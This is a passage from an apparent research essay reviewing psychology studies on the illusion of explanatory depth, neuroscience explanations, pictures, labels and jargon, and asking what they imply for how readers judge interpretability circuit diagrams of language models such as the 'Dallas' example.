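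Explaining one thing can also lower people's ratings of how well they understand something else. After trying to explain how a zip works, for example, people report knowing less about how snow forms. This is more puzzling, because writing about zips can't have revealed a gap in their knowledge of snow. Perhaps failing at one explanation makes them suspect, reasonably, that their other explanations are just as thin. Or they may just be rating themselves more strictly.

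### Whether the drop shows an illusion

The measure relies on people's own ratings, which can fall even if the first rating was accurate. Rozenblit and Keil asked students how well they felt they understood each item, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that this question was ambiguous. A student might reasonably give a zip a high rating because she knows what it is for and how to use it. After she has to write about its mechanism, she may give a lower rating because she is now judging how well she understands the mechanism.

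To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked 83 undergraduates the first question either in its original wording or in a version specifically about the physical and mechanical workings of the devices. The more specific wording considerably reduced the drop, which shrank for the zip and disappeared for the air pump. The experiment had only two test devices and few people in each condition, so it doesn't establish how much of the illusion would remain across a wide range of items. But it is a good reason to think the usual procedure exaggerates how much people overrate their knowledge of mechanisms.

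The objection also applies to circuit diagrams, because "understood" is at least as ambiguous for a language model as for a zip. A reader who claims to understand how Haiku answers the Dallas question may mean only that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, which is true but incomplete. If someone else takes this as a claim to know the mechanism, they will think the model is better understood than it is, even though nobody has misjudged their own knowledge. More specific questions would help, as they did with the air pump.

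People might instead keep the same question in mind but raise their standards. Writing an explanation may make them realise how much a 7 ought to require, so that the same knowledge now gets a 4. Several findings limit how far this can explain the drop:

- The training gave students examples of different levels of understanding before they rated anything, which should have made their standards more stable.
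- Ratings rose again after students read the expert explanation, so they had not simply become reluctant to give high numbers.
- In experiments on political policies, Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman (2013) found that people lowered their ratings after explaining how a policy would work, but not after listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Writing about a topic and then rating it a second time is evidently not enough.

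Fernbach and colleagues also reported that explaining policies made people's political views more moderate. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) could not replicate this effect, but their participants reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them.

Careless first ratings could also explain the drop, since students who don't expect anyone to check may not think hard. In one study, Rozenblit and Keil warned participants at the start that they would have to explain some of the items. The drop was smaller but still statistically significant, so carelessness probably accounts for only part of it.

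Outside judges can check a participant's first rating without relying on the second. Körner and colleagues had judges score the written explanations on the same seven-point scale, so that they could compare the scores with participants' first ratings. This is closer to a measure of tested understanding, although judges can only score what people write down, and some people know more than they can put into words.

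Explaining a mechanism, in particular, may still make people stricter in their ratings, which would easily explain the result about zips and snow. But if people become stricter because they have just realised how much there is to know about a mechanism, their first ratings did rest on a mistake, more or less the one that Rozenblit and Keil describe.

### Beliefs people already have and explanations they are shown

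There is therefore fairly good evidence that people overrate their understanding of mechanisms. After they try to explain one, their ratings of their own understanding typically drop by around a point on a seven-point scale, and by less if the question is precise. Their rough understanding can still be useful, and most people know enough about a zip to operate one.

The larger limitation is that these experiments measure beliefs people already held. The participants had used zips and locks for years before anyone asked about them. Most readers of the Dallas circuit diagram have probably never wondered how Haiku finds the capital of Texas, and if asked before seeing the diagram, they might well say they have no idea. We can't infer from the illusion of explanatory depth whether the diagram will then raise their rating of their own understanding by more than it should.

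The last step of the original procedure most resembles reading a diagram. Students read an expert's explanation and then rated their new understanding. Their ratings went up, but the procedure ended without asking them to explain the item again or answer a new question, so the higher ratings could have been fully justified or badly inflated.

Writers often call both situations the illusion of explanatory depth. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, for instance, cites Rozenblit and Keil to support the claim that people who watch explainer videos are particularly likely to overestimate how much they understand. That may be true, and some of the causes above would apply to a video or a diagram as much as to a bicycle. But to show it, researchers need to give people an explanation, ask how well they understand it and then test them, as Chromik and colleagues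 (2021) did with explanations of an AI system.

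## Whether neuroscience text and brain images make weak explanations convincing

Psychologists have also studied how people rate explanations they are reading for the first time. In the best-known experiments, the explanations mention the brain or come with a picture of it. Writers often cite these experiments as proof that scientific-looking pictures make people believe weak explanations. If the experiments do show this, they would support the argument's third premise, that pictures, visible parts and labels further inflate people's sense of how well they understand something.

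The claim that irrelevant neuroscience text makes people rate an explanation more highly has held up fairly well. People often merge it with the claim that a brain image has the same effect, but that claim mostly hasn't held up.

### Circular explanations with a sentence about the brain

The seductive allure effect is people's tendency to rate an explanation more highly when it includes irrelevant neuroscience. The name comes from *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), by Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and colleagues. They described 18 psychological findings and wrote four explanations of each. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it.

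The good explanation of the curse of knowledge was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who knows less. The bad one was circular, saying only that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Each explanation also had a version with neuroscience, which said that brain scans showed the curse happens "because of the frontal lobe brain circuitry" involved in self-knowledge. Experts confirmed that the added neuroscience explained nothing.

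Participants (81 novices, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course and 48 experts) rated how satisfying they found each explanation, from −3 to +3. All three groups preferred the good explanations to the bad ones. The neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of bad explanations. It didn't raise the experts' ratings of bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of good ones.

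*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) pointed out two weaknesses in the design. The versions with neuroscience were longer, and people tend to like longer explanations. The extra words also interrupted the explanation. In the versions without neuroscience, the word "because" led straight into a restatement of the finding, so the circularity was easy to spot. Adding the neuroscience put brain circuitry after "because" and moved the restatement to a separate sentence. The neuroscience might have worked by hiding the flaw, in which case any other interruption could have done the same.

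### Brain images and bar charts

None of those participants saw a picture. McCabe and Castel (2008) tested the effect of pictures in *Seeing is believing* by giving 156 students three short news articles about invented brain-imaging studies. One article concluded that watching television improves people's maths because watching television and doing arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student read one article with a brain image, one with a bar chart and one with no picture, and rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning in each made sense. Ratings were highest for articles with a brain image. Articles with a bar chart were rated no higher than those with no picture, although students thought articles with either kind of picture were better written.

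In a second experiment, McCabe and Castel tested whether the brain image had done better only because it was a more elaborate picture. They compared it with a colourful map of brain activity that looks less obviously like a brain. The brain image did better again, but the difference (*t* = 1.85 with 128 students) is statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The third experiment used a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans. The 108 students agreed more with its conclusion when it came with a brain image than when it had no picture. The three effect sizes were small to moderate, at 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40.

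The brain image gave readers more information than the bar chart, although McCabe and Castel called the two "informationally equivalent". The chart showed the total activity in the temporal lobe during each task. The image also showed the location and shape of the activity, which were similar for the two tasks. Because the article's argument rested on the similarity between the tasks, the image gave readers more evidence for it than the chart did. Students who found the article more convincing with the image may have been responding to that evidence. The conclusion about maths still didn't follow, but the difference between the two ratings doesn't show that the image had any special power to persuade.

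This objection doesn't apply in the same way to the experiment with the BBC article, which had the largest effect. Other researchers have also tried hardest to repeat that experiment.

### Ten attempts to repeat the image effect

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on the effect but had trouble producing it. They ran ten experiments with the BBC article and 1,971 people, including students, schoolchildren, members of the public and online workers. Half of each group saw the brain image, and everyone rated their agreement with the conclusion from 1 to 4.

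The differences ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 points. When Michael and colleagues combined their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.14. McCabe and Castel had found an increase of 0.26 points. Chance could plausibly explain the variation between the experiments, and neither age nor education made a difference.

One possible reason was that the public had become more sceptical of neuroscience since 2008. To check, Michael and colleagues also repeated the text experiment, using bad explanations with and without neuroscience. The neuroscience text evidently still influenced people. Across five experiments with nearly 800 people, plus the original, it raised ratings by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (0.23 to 0.57). As a share of the scale, that is nearly three times the image effect.

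Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. The text experiments compared explanations with and without any mention of the brain, whereas the BBC article was about brain scans from the first line, with or without a picture. If neuroscience does sway readers, the article's text may have had most of that effect even without the picture. They also suggest that a picture of frontal-lobe activity may be no more useful than an ink blot to someone who doesn't know where the frontal lobes are or how a scan works.

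Cayce Hook and Martha Farah also found little difference in effect between brain pictures and bar charts. In an article for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Munoz quotes Hook as saying that neuroscience may have special persuasive power, but that this is "not necessarily a property of brain images themselves".

The image effect may still exist, but *Fooled By the Brain* (Schweitzer, Baker and Risko, 2013) found it only under limited conditions. In one experiment, a brain image raised ratings by about half a standard deviation when people had just rated comparable material without one, but had no effect when people saw the image first. Outside a laboratory, readers seldom see the same article both with and without an image.

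### Separating the text from the picture

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested text and pictures in the same experiment. They moved the irrelevant neuroscience to the end of the explanations, where it could no longer break up the argument. Some explanations had no neuroscience, some had a sentence of it, and some had that sentence plus a real brain image from a journal. The 91 students rated all three kinds.

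The irrelevant sentence about the brain raised the students' ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale. The picture added another 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a circular explanation with a good one raised ratings by 0.70 points, so the irrelevant sentence had at least as large an effect.

In further experiments, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replaced the neuroscience with irrelevant sentences from other fields. Students rated explanations with neuroscience higher than those with social science, by 0.31 points in one experiment and 0.53 in another, so length alone can't explain the effect. They also rated them 0.33 points higher than explanations with sentences from genetics, physics and other hard sciences. The researchers concluded that the prestige of science doesn't fully explain the effect either, and that people may regard the brain as the best explanation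 of anything the mind does. Students who did better on tests of analytical thinking were generally no less susceptible.

Adding irrelevant social science might make an explanation worse, though, which would make neuroscience look good by comparison. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) avoided this problem by also shortening the explanations that contained neuroscience. Length and neuroscience had separate effects of about the same size. On a scale from −3 to +3, explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without averaged 0.11, while long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. This effect of neuroscience is much smaller than the one Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found. One likely reason is that each participant saw explanations either all with neuroscience or all without, so they couldn't compare the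 two kinds.

Weisberg and colleagues also asked people to choose between a good explanation and a bad one. People generally chose correctly, except when the bad explanation contained neuroscience and the good one didn't. Plain references to the brain had as much effect as jargon.

### A preference for lower-level explanations

The appeal of neuroscience explanations may reflect a more general preference for explanations that refer to smaller parts or more basic processes, as when a biologist explains behaviour with chemistry. Philosophers call these explanations reductive. If people prefer them regardless of content, that preference could affect how they judge circuit diagrams, which explain what a model does by referring to parts inside it.

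Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* with findings from six sciences, ranked from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads at other males. The good explanation was that they are defending their territory, and the bad one was that they are looking for mates and that lizards do this in the mating season. The lower-level versions of both added that aggressive behaviour is associated with testosterone and other hormones, which doesn't explain why other males provoke it.

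The 259 participants gave explanations with irrelevant lower-level information an average rating of 1.26 and those without it 1.04, on the same scale from −3 to +3. Quality mattered far more, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. When Hopkins and colleagues looked at each science separately, the effect of the irrelevant information was statistically significant only for psychology with added neuroscience. It was weaker for the four lower-level sciences, and in social science readers preferred explanations without added psychology.

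Reasonable beliefs about science could produce some of this preference. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, asked 82 people which research methods would help to answer various scientific questions. They mostly chose methods from the same science as the question or from the next more basic one. If they thought that more basic was always better, they might have chosen physics every time.

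The general preference for lower-level explanations has also replicated poorly. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce it in three preregistered online experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect is weaker than previously thought and may be changing over time. According to an entry in FORRT's replication database, *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, Boyce and colleagues (2023) didn't find it either. Their attempt is less informative because it also failed to find a clear preference for good explanations over bad ones (*p* = 0.062), one of the strongest results in the original study. Still, together with the three preregistered failures, it leaves little reason to assume that people generally prefer lower-level explanations.

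### How large the effect is now thought to be

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants, and left out experts. On average, neuroscience raised ratings or shifted judgments by 0.25 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.31). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the neuroscience would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

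The effect varies a lot between experiments. Bennett and McLaughlin estimate that about 87% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. The true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.72, so in some settings adding neuroscience may have no effect or make explanations less convincing. They also found signs of publication bias. Experiments that found no effect may be missing from the literature, so the true average could be lower than the estimated 0.25.

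Some of the variation comes from how the studies were designed. Effects were larger when the same people rated material with and without neuroscience, and text had a larger effect than images. Effects were also larger when people rated how satisfying an explanation was or how well they understood it (0.28) than when they rated whether they agreed with it or found it convincing (0.09). Verdicts in mock trials varied, but neuroscience also affected them less than it affected satisfaction.

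The gap between satisfaction and agreement is the most interesting result for the argument about circuit diagrams, but it should be read with caution. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed it only after seeing the data. Also, of the 18 experiments that measured agreement or convincingness, 11 were the BBC lie-detector experiment and its ten replications, all of which tested a picture. The low figure for convincingness may therefore partly reflect the weaker effect of brain images compared with text.

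Individual experiments that measured several outcomes avoid this problem. Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) gave people a mock news article about a psychology study, with or without irrelevant neuroscience text. The neuroscience text greatly raised people's ratings of their own understanding of the study (*d* = 0.94), but it didn't make the article more convincing or affect whether people noticed a flaw in the study. Similarly, Ikeda and colleagues (2013) found that brain images raised people's ratings of their own comprehension more than a bar graph did, without improving their actual comprehension.

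Ikeda and colleagues' result is the best support for the third premise in this literature, because it concerns a picture and measures both felt and tested understanding. The ten failed replications are limited by comparison, because Michael and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with an article, not whether they understood it. But Fernandez-Duque and colleagues asked about the quality of explanations, which is closer to satisfaction than to agreement, and found that the picture added nothing. So the effect of brain images on felt understanding is still uncertain.

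### Replications in a German lecture hall and online

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, report two studies that came out after the meta-analysis. The first grew out of a lecture on good scientific practice at the University of Göttingen. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students each received a slip of paper with one of the four explanations of the curse of knowledge, and rated it from −2 to +2. Their average ratings were:

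| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Bad explanation | −0.04 | 0.07 |

Adding neuroscience made the good explanation considerably less popular and barely helped the bad one. The seductive allure effect hardly appears here for the curse of knowledge, even though that is the standard example of the effect. Results also varied a lot from year to year, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students, whereas the original study had 22 neuroscience students.

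The second study was preregistered and used all 18 findings. Väth and colleagues put the neuroscience in a separate sentence so that the wording of the explanation stayed the same. Their 430 participants ranged from people who hadn't finished school to professors of neuroscience. This time the effect appeared among people with less expertise and shrank as expertise increased. In the fitted model, the effect reaches zero at roughly the level of a degree in the natural sciences.

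Väth and colleagues found no evidence that the neuroscience helped bad explanations more than good ones. Neither did Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, who had also stopped the extra sentence from interrupting the argument. Hopkins and colleagues found only a marginal difference of this kind for psychology. The popular idea that neuroscience helps bad explanations in particular may therefore come partly from the way the original sentences hid their circularity. A general rise in ratings is still a problem, because a bad explanation that mentions the brain can be rated above a good one that doesn't.

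Differences between the 18 findings mattered about as much as whether an explanation was good or bad. Results from any one example may therefore not generalise, and a study that tested readers on the Dallas diagram alone would have the same problem.

### What carries over to circuit diagrams

The seductive allure effect counts as a mistake only because the added neuroscience is irrelevant, as experts confirmed. But a circuit diagram is usually relevant to the claim it illustrates. The Dallas diagram shows the proposed path by which Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin by way of Texas, and researchers tested that claim by swapping in the California features. If readers find the account more satisfying with the diagram, they may well be right. Showing that they overrate the account would require measuring how much they learned from the diagram.

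Some statements about circuits come close to the circular explanations in these experiments. For example, someone might say that Haiku answered "Austin" because its "say Austin" features were active. Researchers gave those features that name because they make the model more likely to say "Austin", so on its own the statement adds little except that the cause was inside the model. It still sounds more informative than "Haiku answered 'Austin' because it was likely to", much as a mention of the frontal lobe sounded informative to the novices. Explaining the answer through the intermediate step of Texas is different, because that explanation leads to predictions that could have failed.

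If readers respond to circuits as they do to neuroscience, a paper's text may persuade them more than its diagrams. A paper that discusses features and circuits throughout resembles the BBC article, which was full of brain science even without a picture. In these experiments, neuroscience also made explanations more convincing than other sciences did, possibly because people believe that the brain explains the mind. The experiments didn't test whether people similarly believe that the insides of a language model explain its behavior, and it is risky to assume they do, given the failed replications of the wider preference for lower-level explanations.

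Readers' existing opinions could matter too. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) found that people judged the same neuroscience study sound when its result fitted their beliefs and poor when it didn't. A diagram of two-step reasoning might easily satisfy someone who already thinks language models reason, while a sceptic might look for the error nodes.

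The failure to replicate the brain-image effect doesn't show that circuit diagrams are harmless. A coloured patch on a scan means little to most people, which Michael and colleagues thought might be why it didn't influence them. The boxes in the Dallas diagram contain ordinary words, and anyone who knows some American geography can follow the arrows. This makes the diagram more like a labelled drawing of a bicycle pump, which can help people understand how the pump works.

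## How pictures, visible parts and labels change the feeling of understanding

A labelled drawing combines a picture, visible parts and names for those parts. Psychologists have studied each separately, mostly with household devices and natural phenomena, and not all the results support the argument's third premise. An uninformative picture slightly raises people's ratings of their own understanding, and names make explanations more satisfying. But in the largest experiment on visible parts, exposing the parts lowered people's ratings of their understanding by far more than a picture typically raises them.

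### Photos that explain nothing

A photo of a rainbow doesn't show how rainbows form. *Uninformative Photos Can Increase People’s Perceived Knowledge of Complicated Processes* (Cardwell, Lindsay and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such photos make people think they understand the process anyway. In each of the first five experiments, participants judged about 90 phrases, such as "How rainbows form" and "How helicopters fly". A photo of the subject appeared for one second before a third of the phrases, and a grey box before the rest. Participants then rated their knowledge of the process from 1 (nothing) to 6 (everything) or, in two of the experiments, said whether they understood it.

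Photos raised the ratings by an average of 0.17 points and the share of "yes" answers by seven percentage points. The combined effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.27). It came from small increases for most of the processes.

Some of the photos might have taught people something, so Cardwell and colleagues ran a sixth experiment without the ones that looked helpful. They first asked 100 people to write explanations of the processes, with and without the remaining photos. The photos didn't make the explanations deeper. A new group of 256 people still rated their knowledge higher after seeing one of these photos, though only by 0.11 points (*d* = 0.12). The photos therefore seem to have made people feel they understood more without improving their explanations, although the ratings and the explanations came from different people.

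In most of the experiments, the researchers told participants that they wouldn't have to explain anything and asked for a quick gut feeling. They did this because people who expect to explain something may think about it more analytically. The results may therefore apply better to someone who glances at a figure than to someone who works through the paper.

### Ease of processing or an illusion of evidence

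One explanation for these effects is that a picture makes a topic easier to think about, and people mistake this ease for knowledge. Participants in two of the photo experiments did respond faster after a photo, by 0.15 seconds in one and 0.3 seconds in the other. Another explanation is that people treat the picture as evidence. Photos usually record real events, and people may assume that a photo was included for a reason.

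Both explanations usually predict the same result, but *When photos backfire* (Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, 2021) identifies a case where their predictions differ. Suppose someone has to guess whether shrimp will have gone up in price more than roses. People tend to think about the first item, shrimp, before comparing it with roses. A photo of shrimp should therefore make the claim easier to process, while a photo of roses should make it harder. If people treated photos as evidence, either photo should make the claim more believable.

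The researchers ran two experiments, each with about 600 online participants. In the first, participants judged 53% of such claims true with no photo, 58% with a photo of the first item and 48% with a photo of the second. The second experiment showed a similar pattern, though the overall drop for photos of the second item was not statistically significant. A photo of the first item had a clear effect only when that item was unfamiliar and hard to picture, like betel, and a photo of the second item had a clear effect only when the first was familiar and easy to picture. Ease of processing explains this pattern much better than the idea that people treat photos as evidence.

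These experiments measured whether people believed a claim, not whether they felt they understood it. Cardwell and colleagues also favour ease of processing as the explanation for felt understanding, but they mention two other possibilities. People may believe that photos bring knowledge, or the photos may have hidden the complexity of the processes by showing the result, such as a rainbow, but not the steps that produce it.

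If ease of processing matters, a circuit diagram could have a larger effect than a photo of a rainbow, because the inside of a language model is very hard to picture without help. But the experiments with shrimp and roses don't rule out that some readers treat a circuit diagram as evidence. Readers who treat the Dallas diagram this way are at least partly right, because it summarises real measurements.

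### Diagrams that accompany a text

People also expect diagrams to help them learn. In *Metacomprehension judgements reflect the belief that diagrams improve learning from text* (2010), Serra and Dunlosky found that people who studied a text with diagrams thought they had learned more than people who studied the text alone. They also did better on a test, so their higher ratings may have been justified. In a second experiment, another group studied the text with pictures that didn't improve test scores, but rated their learning as highly as the people with the useful diagrams did.

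Pictures don't always distort people's judgment in this way. In *Instructional Visuals Affect Students' Judgments of Drawing When Learning from Science Text* (2021), students read four texts and predicted how well they would do on a test, how well they could explain the material and how well they could draw it. Pictures didn't affect comprehension scores. They did make students worse at judging which texts they had understood better, but only when students based that judgment on how well they could draw the material. According to *Metacognitive effects of instructional visuals*, people judge their comprehension more accurately when they consider whether they could explain or summarise a topic, but students tend to rely on more superficial cues.

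Circuit diagrams are meant to show a mechanism, but that mechanism may be wrong. *When illustrations mislead* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how diagrams of wrong mechanisms affected 179 young adults in China, who read short texts about volcanoes and glaciers. Some saw correct diagrams, some saw similar-looking diagrams with errors, and some saw none. The incorrect volcano diagram showed magma coming from a huge underground lake connected to the Earth's core.

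The average test score, out of 20, was 14.9 with the correct diagrams, 14.4 with text alone and 13.0 with the wrong diagrams. Wrong diagrams lowered scores, while correct ones had no clear advantage over text alone on questions that required inference. The drop was largest among people with poor reading comprehension, whose predicted score fell from 14.1 with text alone to 11.6 with the wrong diagrams. The predicted score of good readers didn't fall. The researchers suggest that good readers are better at keeping to the text when a picture conflicts with it. That ability wouldn't protect the reader of an interpretability paper if the text and the diagram contained the same mistake.

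Unlike the volcano study, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* measured how well people thought they had understood, though it used videos. The researchers showed 149 physics learners one of two nearly identical videos about force. One was correct, and the other taught common misconceptions, such as the idea that a moving object stores force. Learners who watched the incorrect video ended up with more misconceptions and less correct knowledge, but they were just as convinced that they had understood as those who watched the correct one. The researchers had expected them to be more convinced, because misconceptions fit everyday experience well.

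There is less evidence that pictures persuade people just by looking scientific. Tal and Wansink (2014) reported that seemingly trivial charts strengthened people's belief that a drug worked. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, repeated the experiment four times with 623 people in total. Adding a chart to the text did not make it more persuasive, and sometimes made it less so. The chart did seem to help people understand how effective the drug was, though probably only very slightly. These are the only replications listed in FORRT's *Blinded with science* entry. Like the failed replications with brain images, they suggest that a chart or diagram won't persuade readers merely because it looks scientific.

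### Seeing the parts

Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of devices with mostly visible parts, such as bicycles, higher than their understanding of devices with hidden parts. However, *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts. People may say they understand a bicycle better than a television because a bicycle is simpler.

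Zemla and Corral, who wrote that paper, avoided this problem by showing people the same devices in different ways. They asked 329 students to rate how well they understood each of 41 devices. Half the students saw photos of the whole devices, and the others saw photos with the parts exposed, such as a car with its bonnet open or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 for devices with exposed parts. Ratings were lower with the parts exposed for 40 of the 41 devices, and the exception, a spray bottle, showed almost no difference. As a share of the scale, the gap is more than five times the average effect of the uninformative photos.

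Students who saw the dismantled stapler rated their understanding lower, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that visible parts make people overrate their understanding. If seeing parts were enough to create a feeling of understanding, these students should have given higher ratings.

Zemla and Corral attribute the gap to people confusing knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works, which may also inflate ratings of zips. Seeing a stapler's spring and metal plates makes a student think about the mechanism, which she knows less about than what the stapler does. This fits Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's finding that people rate themselves lower from the start when asked specifically about physical workings.

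But the students may also have seen parts they didn't recognise and sensibly concluded that they knew less than they had thought. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second experiment without pictures, in which 381 students rated the same devices. Some also answered true-or-false questions about what things are for, such as whether people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. Others answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. None of the questions mentioned any of the 41 devices.

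Students who had been thinking about mechanisms rated their understanding at 4.84 on average, compared with 5.10 for those who had been thinking about functions and 5.11 for those who saw no statements. Thinking about mechanisms therefore seems to lower felt understanding, even when people learn nothing new about the device. But the difference is much smaller than in the first experiment, so unfamiliar parts could explain much of the difference there. The statements about mechanisms were also harder, and may have lowered ratings just by making students less confident.

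The 5.11 average can also serve as a rough baseline for the first experiment, which had no group without pictures. Compared with this baseline, photos of whole devices raised ratings by about 0.26 points, and photos of exposed parts lowered them by about 0.89. These figures are approximate because the baseline comes from a different sample of students, but they suggest that a picture can raise or lower how well people feel they understand a device, depending on what it shows.

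The lower ratings were probably more accurate, since people usually overrate their knowledge of mechanisms, but neither experiment tested how much the students knew.

### What a name adds

In a play by Molière, a medical student says that opium makes people sleep because it contains a "dormitive virtue", and his examiners are delighted. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *The explanatory effect of a label*, found that similar explanations satisfy real people. They had 160 adults each read about one of four kinds of odd behaviour. In one story, a man called Randy took an expensive painting from his office because a colleague had jokingly told him to. Some participants read that Randy tended to imitate other people and obey their commands. Others read that he had "Depathapy" and then read the same description.

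The researchers had made up the name, so it added no information about Randy beyond the description. But including it raised participants' average satisfaction with the explanation from 3.40 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale. Participants given the name were also more likely to think that the tendency had the same cause in everyone who had it.

Two more experiments tested what people were inferring from the name. The name still made the explanation more satisfying when both explanations called the tendency a "condition", but it no longer made a significant difference when both said that the condition caused the tendency. Giffin and colleagues concluded that people take a name as a sign of an underlying cause. This is often a reasonable guess, since doctors name diseases whose symptoms have a common cause. The experiments covered only explanations of strange human behaviour, so names may have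 less effect elsewhere.

If names in circuit diagrams work the same way, a label such as "say Austin" could strengthen the impression that the box it names is a reusable part of the model. Ameisen and colleagues' prompts ending in "during" give reason to doubt that it is.

A name also seems to explain more when many people use it. Hemmatian and Sloman first reported this in 2018 for labels that gave no substantive information. Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman studied it further with diagnoses in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?* (2020). In an example on a poster by Hemmatian (2020), a psychiatrist asks two colleagues why a patient has certain symptoms, and they answer, "Because she has favoniphobia." Favoniphobia is just an invented name for those symptoms, but people still thought this was a better explanation when the label was commonly used.

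Participants preferred explanations with widely used labels even when they read that the symptoms occurred together by accident and had no common cause. Wide use of the label even led them to believe that there was a common cause. Mental health professionals were generally unimpressed by uninformative explanations, but they too preferred those with widely used labels. Some names in interpretability research, such as "Name Mover Heads", have appeared in print for years and could seem to explain more for that reason alone.

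Technical terms can have a similar effect. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. One circular explanation of why some sweets give off sparks when crushed was little more than a statement that crushing them can produce light. Adding jargon, such as a mention of colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves, made circular explanations like this one more satisfying but didn't do the same for complete explanations. Participants noticed the gaps in the circular explanations but seemed to assume that the jargon filled them, even when the researchers had invented the terms.

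The jargon didn't make the circular explanations easier to understand, and it made them harder when it replaced ordinary words. People can evidently be satisfied by an explanation they know they don't fully follow. This resembles the second kind of overestimation in the argument's conclusion, where readers don't claim to understand a model themselves but believe the researchers do.

After reading a circular explanation with jargon, people also expected others to think more highly of an explanation they might write themselves. These expectations fell once they had written one. Overall, other participants rated the explanations higher than the writers had expected, whether or not the writers had read jargon. This contradicted Cruz and Lombrozo's prediction that people would overrate their own explanations.

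### Which of these cases a circuit diagram resembles

A circuit diagram shows a model's parts, just as the photo of the dismantled stapler shows the stapler's. If it has the same effect, someone who sees the Dallas diagram may wonder how the "Texas" features become active, realise that she doesn't know, and rate her understanding lower.

However, the photo showed unlabelled pieces of metal, while the diagram shows a few tidy boxes containing familiar words and connected by arrows. If the students gave lower ratings because they didn't recognise the parts, words like "Texas" and "capital" probably won't lower ratings in the same way. If they gave lower ratings because the parts made them think about mechanisms, labels such as "say Austin" may turn attention back to functions.

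The clean diagram therefore probably creates a stronger feeling of understanding than the full attribution graph, which is more like the dismantled stapler. It probably also creates a stronger feeling than the same drawing with its boxes labelled A, B and C. These are inferences, because none of these experiments used circuit diagrams. The experiments on names also measured satisfaction with an explanation more often than people's ratings of their own understanding.

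Even if the inference is correct, readers would be partly justified in feeling that they understand more, because they do learn from the diagram that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step.

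## What user studies of AI explanations found

The experiments described so far used things like zips, brain scans and photos of rainbows. Researchers in explainable AI, a field that tries to make AI systems understandable to their users, have run similar experiments with explanations of AI systems. Their results bear on the argument's fourth premise, that such explanations raise felt understanding, or trust, more than they raise tested understanding.

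*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies, published over about five years, before large language models came into wide use. The review concluded that explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding and on trust.

This fits the premise, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The review lists 22 papers that measured felt understanding and 25 that measured tested understanding, but only nine that measured both. Researchers have to measure both for the same explanation to show that it raises one more than the other. Otherwise, the explanations that made people feel they understood may not be the ones that failed to help them in tests.

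### Predicting a loan model's estimates

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) measured both how well people thought they understood an AI model and how well they actually did, using a procedure adapted from Rozenblit and Keil's. Participants played private lenders. For each loan applicant, they saw the model's estimate of the risk that the applicant would miss a payment, based on seven facts such as education and credit history.

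The explanations coloured each fact red if it raised the estimate and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. For one borrower, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by seven percentage points. Each explanation covered one borrower, much as an attribution graph covers one prompt, so participants had to work out for themselves how the model behaved in general.

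The researchers ran the study with 107 people online and with 40 people whom a researcher supervised by video call. Participants rated their understanding of the model after each stage, from 1 to 7. Their average ratings were:

| Stage | Online (107 people) | Supervised (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After studying estimates without explanations | 4.33 | (no such stage) |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
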